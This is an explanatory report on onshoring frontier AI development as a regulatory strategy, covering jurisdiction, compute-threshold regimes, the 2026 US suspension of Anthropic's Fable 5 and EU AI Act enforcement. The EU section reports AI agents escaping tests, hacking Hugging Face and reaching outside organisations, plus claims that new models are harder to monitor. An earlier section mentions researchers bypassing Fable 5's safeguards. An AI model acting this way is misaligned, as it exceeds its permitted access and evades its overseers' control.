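# Onshoring frontier AI development as a regulatory strategy: the case for and against hosting advanced models at home

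## What does it mean to onshore frontier AI development?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies make them, mostly in two countries. Onshoring frontier AI development means bringing or keeping that work within a country's territory and legal reach. Governments consider it for growth, defence and secure access to the technology. Some also give a regulatory reason, claiming that a state can more easily inspect, compel and cooperate with a developer (the company or public body that trains and controls a model) when development happens on the state's own soil. Opponents reply that rules on who may sell in a country achieve much of the same effect, or that hosting costs too much, brings new risks and makes governments lenient.

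A frontier AI developer can have its registered office in one country, its researchers in another and its computers in a third. A government that hosts only one of these has fewer ways to regulate the developer than one that hosts all three. GZERO Media (2023) treated each company as being in one place when it argued that Washington could better control Google, Microsoft and OpenAI because all three are based in the United States.

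### How a frontier model is made, and where

Development begins with research. Staff test ideas about data, model design and training methods in small experiments and keep the ones that work. This happens wherever the researchers and their test computers are. It produces knowledge, which travels easily. Janet Egan studies AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In an interview with Walker (2026), *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, she said that better algorithms spread fast and that governments find them much harder to hold back than computing power.

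The next stage is training, in which the developer runs a very large body of text and other data through specialised chips, often for months. This produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Training is the stage most clearly tied to a physical location. Egan says companies dislike splitting a training run over more than two countries or a handful of sites, because training works better when the chips are close together. She adds that outside researchers estimate that training and research account for about a third to half of the companies' spending on computing power, although the companies do not confirm the figure.

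To turn the raw model into a product, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, rewards it for completing tasks and adds safeguards against misuse. This requires a copy of the weights and a data centre, which need not be the one where the raw model was trained. The stage has no firm end. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that updates, user feedback and links to outside services can gradually bring foreign dependencies into a model that a country built at home.

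In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use a model on the company's servers before it is released, and sometimes without any release. Egan cites an estimate that the models inside US companies are two to three months more advanced than the ones the public can use, and she describes them as the most capable and the least safeguarded. A regulator whose powers begin when a product goes on sale learns about this stage only if the developer volunteers the information.

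A developer can release a model in two ways. The first is to keep the weights and offer the model as a service over the internet. The computing power used to run the model is called inference compute, as distinct from the training compute used to make it, and the developer can spread it over many countries. The second is to publish the weights for anyone to download, after which the model has no single location.

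*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes checks that follow much the same sequence. A company would notify the government of a planned training run, assess its risks beforehand, and show how it protects the data centre and the weights from theft. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and inspections could follow in time. Independent testers would examine the model before release. Belfield wants these checks for models "trained within its territory, or by companies headquartered in its territory". Most of the difficulty comes from covering both cases, because a company may be headquartered in one country and train its models in another.

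### Five things that can sit in different countries

A hypothetical developer, Tarnmoor, has its legal seat in Canada, where its board meets, and its researchers work in Britain. It trains a model in a rented data centre in Norway, where the weights are first created, and later copies the weights to servers in Canada. From there it serves users in all three countries and elsewhere.

| Part of the business | Where it is | What the government there can physically reach |
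|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Canada | Directors, company records, bank accounts |
| Research staff | Britain | People, offices, laptops |
| Training data centre | Norway | The building, the chips, the power supply |
| Model weights | Norway, later also Canada | Any copy on servers in the country |
| Service to users | All three, and elsewhere | Local sales, payments and network access |

Canada and Norway are both host states, Canada because the developer is based there and Norway because it trains its models there. Britain is harder to classify because it has the people who know most about the model but not the developer's seat or the training hardware. The weights are the hardest of the five to place in a single country. If Norwegian police sealed the data centre, Tarnmoor would lose its next training run but would still serve customers from the Canadian copy of the finished model.

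Real companies are split between countries in similar ways. DeepMind was a British company until Google, an American one, bought it in 2014, and much of its research still takes place in London. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a one-gigawatt data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates, for OpenAI, which is based in the United States. A local office may also do very little development work. The Australian branches of the leading AI companies are largely for sales and government relations, according to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*.

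### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make a rule that covers someone, from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel obedience by inspection, seizure or arrest. Enforcement jurisdiction normally stops at the border.

A state can base a rule on several grounds. Under the territorial principle, it regulates what happens on its soil, so Norway can set safety conditions for Tarnmoor's data centre. Under the nationality principle, it regulates its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so Canada can tell Tarnmoor how to run the same data centre. Effects-based jurisdiction covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Kenya, where Tarnmoor has only users, could use it to regulate a model that helps criminals attack Kenyan banks. Sources differ on how to count these grounds. *Realspace Sovereigns in Cyberspace*,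 an older paper on internet domain names, finds at least three and as many as five. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) relies on the American legal restatement, which treats effects as part of the territorial principle.

Each ground already has an example in technology law or in proposals for it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 rests on nationality. It lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad, as Chatham House explains. California ties several of its AI laws to where the user is, regardless of where the company is registered. One of them covers systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). For Britain, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues,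 2024) suggests a clause covering foreign systems with "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. The clause is meant as a backstop for emergencies, and the paper warns the government against pushing its power too far beyond its own jurisdiction.

None of these claims guarantees control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* argues that a government's ability to get at the data in a data centre or restrict the use of its chips depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The legal case for onshoring rests on this gap between claiming authority and enforcing it. A country with many users can often find legal grounds to regulate a foreign developer, but hosting gives it something to enforce its rules against, such as an office to search, a director to summon or a machine to switch off. In June 2026, for instance,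 the US Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model with only an unpublished letter to the company, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts.

How much each location matters also depends on what a law regulates. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to aim American rules at large AI developers as companies, much as financial and insurance law does, instead of at particular models or uses. The developer's legal seat would matter a great deal under such a law. If a law instead covered the security of chips and model weights, the location of the data centre would matter more.

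### Four policies that share the name

Countries that already have frontier AI developers, above all the United States, can try to keep them from leaving. A government can use export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreign nationals, or it can use emergency powers. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block a departing company from moving its funds, physical assets and weights. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centres abroad. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials. Such a tax would affect where companies build data centres, but not where they are based or where their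 staff work.

A country without a frontier developer may try to persuade a foreign one to move its headquarters there or, more modestly, to open a research laboratory. The host then gains jurisdiction over the developer's people and premises in the country. If the parent company stays abroad, its home state keeps a claim to jurisdiction based on nationality, so the developer answers to two governments.

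Hosting a foreign developer's data centres requires less of the company. The agreements that the United States announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 are of this type. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that they could place some of America's consequential strategic assets in a volatile region. For the host, much depends on what the data centres are used for. A site that only answers users' questions holds a copy of the model's weights, but none of the training happens there.

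The remaining policy is to build a national model, with the state backing a domestic developer so that the country does not have to depend on foreign ones. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) lists such projects in seven countries. Few came near the frontier. Singapore's first SEA-LION models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), compared with Chavez's figure of roughly 1.8 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4. Taiwan's TAIDE and the second version of SEA-LION both started from Llama, a family of models whose weights the American company Meta had published. Only the further training happened at home, so no Taiwanese or Singaporean regulator could have inspected the original training run.

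Data localisation is a different policy, which requires companies to store data from a country inside that country. As Singh and Sengupta note, it does not stop a foreign company from managing or working with the data. Norway could require Norwegian medical records to stay in Norway without hosting any training runs, and Tarnmoor's training run in Norway could use text from around the world.

Sovereign AI is a wider aim than any of the four policies: national control over some or all of the chips, data centres, data and models that a country relies on. Definitions vary. Chavez has in mind a government policy of placing AI in the hands of domestic actors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the World Economic Forum on reducing reliance on foreign technology, and argues that countries in practice settle for partial sovereignty, with control over some layers and dependence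 in others. Singh and Sengupta express the matter of degree as a weighted sum:

S = w<sub>D</sub>D + w<sub>C</sub>C + w<sub>M</sub>M + w<sub>N</sub>N

D stands for control over data, C for computing infrastructure, M for control over models and N for the fit with national languages and values. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w, which add up to 1, reflect a government's priorities. M depends partly on D multiplied by C, so a country that buys chips but neglects data gets less control over models than one would expect from its spending.

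No term in the sum measures whether a regulator can inspect a developer or compel it to act. A country could score well with a controllable national model several years behind the frontier, yet have no power over the companies whose models its citizens use. Attracting a foreign developer fails Chavez's test because the company is not a domestic actor, but it may give a regulator much of what advocates of onshoring promise.

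### Where the frontier is, and who wants to regulate it from home

Only the United States and China are advancing the frontier of AI. CSET puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. The National Law Review article cites US government evaluations from mid-2026 that placed leading Chinese models about six to eight months behind American ones. Other countries have less to build on. Britain has Google DeepMind's researchers, and France has Mistral. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* calls Mistral Europe's best model maker, but dismisses any state-backed attempt to catch up with the American frontier. Nearly every other government would therefore have to begin onshoring with a foreign company.

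Most arguments for onshoring are economic or strategic. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* (2026) begins with investment, clean energy and start-ups, then adds that AI companies with a real presence in a country would have stronger reasons to consider its policy aims and work with its AI safety institute. Walker's interview with Egan leaves out the economics and covers access to the best models, enough computing power at home to keep essential services running, and influence over how developers govern their systems, which is the only regulatory argument of the three.

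Egan's version of it starts from Australia's limited influence. She says a country of its size can write excellent rules with no effect on where AI goes, because its market is too small for companies to adapt their products to it, as they might for the European Union. If companies train models there, the government can ask for incident reports, a role in testing, and information about internal models as well as released ones. She admits she has not worked out the terms in depth. Her mechanism also differs from the lawyers' mechanism. She says AI companies are already cooperating with Australia's safety institute, before any large training site exists there, because they hope to build, and she expects much of that access to disappear once they choose another country. Australia's bargaining position may therefore be strongest before any chips arrive.

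## What can a government do to a developer on its own soil?

Egan's argument is about what a developer will concede while it still hopes to build. A stronger argument for onshoring is that once the developer has arrived, the government can compel it as well as ask.

A country that only uses foreign models can impose one heavy penalty, which is to shut the developer out of its market. The developer may leave if obeying would cost more than the lost sales. A host state can threaten what the developer needs to do business anywhere. It can also act before the first sale, which matters if someone steals the weights during training. Officials may also learn more from close contact than from paperwork. An inspector who has been inside the company knows which engineer to call and which test results to ask for, and the engineers know that she can come back with a warrant.

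### Powers at each stage of a model's life

How much of this a country gets depends on which part of the developer it hosts.

| Stage | What the host state could do | Location it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Require notice of a planned training run | Legal seat or training data centre |
| Before training | Withhold chips or electricity | Training data centre |
| During training | Enter the site and inspect the chips | Training data centre |
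| During training | Order a halt | Data centre, to stop the machines; legal seat, to instruct the directors |
| Internal deployment | Hear and protect whistleblowers | Wherever the staff work |
| Internal deployment | Place evaluators inside the company | Research offices, plus access to a copy of the weights |
| Release | Forbid, delay or limit the launch | Legal seat, or the servers that run the model |
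| Any stage | Demand records | Legal seat, or any office that holds them |
| After a breach | Fine the company or prosecute executives | Legal seat for the fine; the executive's whereabouts for an arrest |

Tarnmoor, the hypothetical developer discussed earlier, has its seat in Canada, its researchers in Britain and a rented training site in Norway. Norway could stop a training run fastest, by sealing the building or cutting the power. Both methods are crude, because other tenants of the data centre might lose their electricity too, and officials cannot tell from idle chips what the half-trained model can do. Canada could order the directors to stop the run, and fine or prosecute them if they refused. This would take longer, but the order would also cover Tarnmoor's next run, wherever the company held it. Canada could also demand records stored abroad, on the same nationality principle that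 the United States uses in the CLOUD Act.

Britain may still be the best placed of the three to find out what is happening inside Tarnmoor. A researcher in London who believes the company has hidden a worrying test result can take it to a British regulator, and British employment law would normally decide whether the company may dismiss her for it. This protection matters most during internal deployment, when no outside users can notice a problem. Evaluators placed inside the company would also work in the London offices, although they would need access to a working copy of the model as well as to the people who built it. The host government can insist on both, while a foreign government needs the developer's agreement.

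A government needs legislation to use these powers, even on its own soil. The police can physically enter any building in their country, but an inspector needs a law that sets out when she may enter, what she may take and how much danger justifies a halt.

### Belfield's regime for large training runs

Belfield's proposal, a detailed attempt to write those rules, starts with a threshold based on training compute. Nobody knows how dangerous a model is until the developer has trained and tested it, but the developer knows in advance roughly how much computing the training run will take. Belfield therefore uses compute as a stand-in for risk. Runs below 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform, would be exempt from the extra scrutiny.

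By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. A run in 2030 could take 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>, two thousand times the threshold. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it still covers only the few companies at the frontier, each of which trains such a model once or twice a year.

Above the line, the regulator's role would grow in steps. At first, developers would only have to notify the regulator of a planned run. Later, they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, like those operators prepare for nuclear power plants. The case would cover the capabilities the developer expects, the security of the site and the plans for testing, and outside assessors would comment on it. Eventually the regulator might have to approve the run before it began, as regulators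 already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

Security rules would tighten at the same time. The research institute RAND grades protection against theft on a scale from SL1 to SL5. According to Belfield, no company in September 2024 met SL3, the level at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Companies may need help from their own government's intelligence agencies to reach SL5, which means withstanding a hostile state. A host government is better placed than a foreign regulator to give that help, because the agencies would have to share secrets with the company.

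Belfield's proposed data-centre usage reports, continuous and anonymised, are meant to expose secret training runs. One technique is to send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. This tells the auditor whether a chip is in use without revealing the content of the work. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the site matches the reports. The government would halt a run that broke the rules, and could penalise the developer and the data centre in proportion to their blame.

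The final check, which Belfield calls a release gate, comes when the developer wants to put the model on the market. Independent testers, who would already have run some tests during training, might then get access to the model's weights. If the results fell short, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before authorising the release.

Belfield argues that developers would accept all this because they need chips. The most advanced chips are scarce, and a frontier training run requires an enormous concentration of them. A government could let only compliant developers accumulate that many. This would be a stronger incentive than a fine, which a rich company can pay and then continue training, because no company can start a frontier run without the chips. The incentive works only if the government can control who gets them.

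A country that hosts every part of a developer could run this whole regime. Norway, which hosts only Tarnmoor's data centre, could collect usage reports and halt a training run, but it could not block the model's release once the company had copied the finished weights to Canada.

The scheme's weak point is its assumption that training compute indicates how dangerous a model is. Belfield concedes that the scheme loses much of its purpose if better algorithms cut the compute a frontier model needs, or if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in one design might take 10<sup>24</sup> in another that uses more compute when the model runs. The second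 developer would be a hundredfold below the notification threshold and would not have to notify the regulator.

Political conditions have also become less favorable to Belfield's proposal, which built on American reporting requirements under Executive Order 14110. That order is no longer in force. The European Union still has a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which it applies to foreign developers too.

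### Controls on a model in use

If some of the danger appears only when a model runs, a regulator needs powers at that stage as well. Ansari examined twenty technical controls on inference and compared them with what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service already offer their customers. Fifteen of the twenty rest on technology in commercial use. Ansari then asked which ones a single country's regulator could build its rules around, and found seven:

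- a record of the computing that each request uses;
- verified customer accounts, so that the provider can trace a request to whoever sent it;
- a licence or access decision for each deployment;
- filters that block harmful output;
- limits on the regions where a model runs or is available;
- caps on how much one customer can use;
- an off-switch that suspends a running deployment.

Nine more controls, such as published test results and records of an AI agent's actions, could support these. Ansari rates the other four as irrelevant to a domestic regulator for now because no provider sells them. One example is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer.

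The ratings measure whether a regulator could demand a control today, not whether the control would withstand a determined opponent. Output filters, for instance, work well against ordinary users but poorly against someone who has the weights and retrains the model to evade them. Ansari alone assigned the twenty technical-readiness ratings, and a second rater repeated only seven of them, agreeing on five.

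A domestic regulator can apply the seven controls only to companies and users inside its territory and to foreign providers that sell or operate there. None of the controls applies to a foreign state that runs a model on its own machines. Ansari warns that a determined company can move its inference abroad rather than comply.

This finding helps the case for onshoring less than it appears to, because any country with enough customers can demand output filters or an off-switch as a condition of sale, whether or not it hosts the developer. Ansari argues that for much of the world, inference is the only stage at which regulators have real influence. But the controls mostly miss misconduct by the developer itself. Ansari tested each of the twenty controls against a developer acting in bad faith, at three levels of capability. In 45 of the 60 combinations the control did not apply, because the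 damage happens before the model begins to answer requests. A host state's access to staff, laboratories and training sites would matter most at that earlier stage.

### How the United States switched off Fable 5

Washington had no law like Belfield's when it moved against Anthropic in June 2026, but it did have an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would engage with the government before releasing a frontier model and give officials up to 30 days of early access. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the scheme had more substance than the word "voluntary" suggests, with classified tests run by the National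 Security Agency. But Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) stresses that the order expressly disclaimed any power to create licences or permits for AI models.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic's teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. No tester found a universal method of defeating them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

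On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a government licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restriction, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter.

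The government's reasons for acting emerged piecemeal. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government had learned of their report. A US official gave Axios a slightly different account, saying another company claimed to have broken Mythos's safeguards, according to CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. On the day the government acted, Anthropic complained that officials had described their evidence to it only orally.

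The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, and left its other models running. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. A foreign national might be a customer in Paris, a French engineer at a bank in Chicago or one of Anthropic's own researchers in California. The regional limits on Ansari's list cannot identify the second or third, because they depend on location rather than nationality. Many requests are also sent automatically. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points to office tools and autonomous agents that do this. A business would have to know whether a foreign employee was behind each request.

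Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of approved American organisations. It also exempted those organisations' foreign staff and Anthropic's own. Until then, Anthropic's foreign employees had needed a licence to use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

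In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these terms from his letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw.

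Anthropic's own list is more specific. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. The company will quickly notify officials of serious ways to bypass its safeguards, set aside computing power for government research, and help write a shared, voluntary standard for the industry. It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the order, because Anthropic describes the commitments as a mixture of new proposals and work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

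The company also trained a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report. It says the filter stops that technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

Whether the order reduced any danger is disputed. Anthropic reproduced the report's most serious finding with all eight of the other models it tested, some of them much weaker. If that is right, anyone who wanted this capability could have found it elsewhere throughout those 18 days. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and outsiders cannot check it without the government's evidence.

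The episode is good evidence that a host can act fast. The Commerce Department stopped a product used around the world three days after its launch, without sending an inspector or going to court. A country that only had users of Fable 5 could at most have blocked it within its own borders. The United States had this power because Anthropic is an American company with executives and assets there. Nothing in the letter depended on where Anthropic had trained the model, so the case shows little about the value of hosting a data centre.

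This case is weaker evidence that a host government learns more about models than other governments do. American officials had tested Fable 5 before the launch, but the warning that prompted them to act came from another company's researchers. Britain's institute had taken part in the same tests, even though Anthropic is not based in Britain. The department also acted when the model was already on sale, and at that stage a country where the model is only sold has some power of its own.

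### The legal ground for the order

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, an export-control tool that the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. A general rule would have had to name the technology and apply to every company that makes it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries including China and Russia.

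Mayer Brown's lawyers consider several steps in the letter's reasoning new. Earlier American rules on AI exports covered model weights, but this letter covered the model itself. The statute defines controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, which the letter did not name.

The treatment of online access is a bigger departure. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the weights. The department's export bureau said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. The lawyers accept that what the models could reportedly do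 gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. However, they find no precedent for using a regulation about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. A company with a product offline has good reason to prefer a quick settlement to a slow judgment, so a host government can obtain compliance even when its legal authority is doubtful.

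Private letters also make it hard to judge the government's motives. Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration for months, and in March the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". The Commerce Department may have acted only on the security report, but it published no reasons and set no general standard, so neither Anthropic's competitors nor the public could tell. Other developers could not work out what would lead to the same treatment. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would serve Anthropic's interests as a developer, but Belfield's regime has most of the same features: a threshold that companies know in advance, written evidence, and tests that finish before public release. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller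 change within existing law, in which the department could publish a temporary control that sets out the technical features of concern and applies to every developer.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had already previewed the model's capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

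OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Around 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The administration was to approve customers case by case. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found it unclear how customers could qualify.

Here the government saw a frontier model and had a say in its launch before the public could use it, which is what advocates of onshoring promise. It did this without issuing an order. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. By 26 June, though, OpenAI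 had seen Anthropic lose its two best models for a fortnight, and it knew that the department could send another letter.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step towards a general release in the following weeks. It objected to making such a process the long-term default, because users and security staff would go without the best tools, and it wanted a repeatable procedure instead. A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Anthropic's customer could at least ask a judge to strike down Lutnick's letter, but a business left off OpenAI's list would struggle to find a government decision to contest.

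## How far can a country regulate a developer it does not host?

Few governments could have asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, because few have any power over its directors. A country without a frontier developer can still set conditions for selling to its people. This approach, called market-access regulation, is the main alternative to onshoring. If a large market gives a regulator enough influence, the country does not need to attract a laboratory or build a data centre.

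The European Union has taken this approach furthest. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### What the AI Act asks of a foreign developer

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Tarnmoor, spread over Canada, Britain and Norway, has nothing in any EU member state, but once it sells its model to German customers, it has the same duties as a German developer. It must document how it built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and Article 55 also requires Tarnmoor to test the model, assess and reduce the most serious risks,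 protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A developer from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it starts selling there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A representative who believes that the developer is breaking the law must resign and tell the AI Office why. Mätzler, whose firm does this work for developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have made the appointment. A representative gives the regulator an address and a file of documents, but cannot halt a training run outside the EU.

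The Commission's powers increase in steps. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information, and it can fine a developer for a false or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The developer then has to provide access to the model over the internet or by other technical means, and this access can include the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, can have the model restricted in the EU, withdrawn or recalled.

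Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Suppose Tarnmoor had a turnover of 20 billion euros last year, of which 4 billion came from the EU. The largest possible fine would be 600 million euros, equal to 11 days of its worldwide sales or 55 days of its EU sales. The 15-million-euro figure matters only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros.

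Whether this would change Tarnmoor's behaviour depends on what the Commission wants. If Tarnmoor makes a profit of 1 billion euros a year in the EU, it will readily pay 100 million for better security. If the Commission demands a change that would cost 2 billion a year worldwide, Tarnmoor would do better to leave the EU. The maximum fine also lags behind a growing company's turnover, because the Act bases it on the previous year's figure. If Tarnmoor's turnover doubles this year, the maximum falls to 1.5 per cent of its current turnover.

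### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or 29 August, according to Mondaq. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on security, and about twenty companies received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients. None of these is headquartered in the EU, so the Commission was using the Act on companies that supposedly cannot be regulated without onshoring.

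Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at leading laboratories. In July an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

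*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these hacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report without independently verifying it. The two companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

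The Commission asked more questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

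So far the Commission has made companies answer questions but has not announced a fine or restricted a model. The US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission, which has to follow a published procedure and give reasons. But speed would matter if a dangerous model were already in use, and nobody yet knows how quickly the Commission can use its powers under the Act.

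The AI Office may also have too few staff. It employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers this nowhere near enough. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. Until those are ready, it has to rely heavily on what the developers tell it.

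### Models that never go on sale

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. The Act also has recitals, which are explanatory passages that help courts interpret it. One recital states that the duties should not apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

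The Commission reads the law more broadly. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission as saying that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that officials can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

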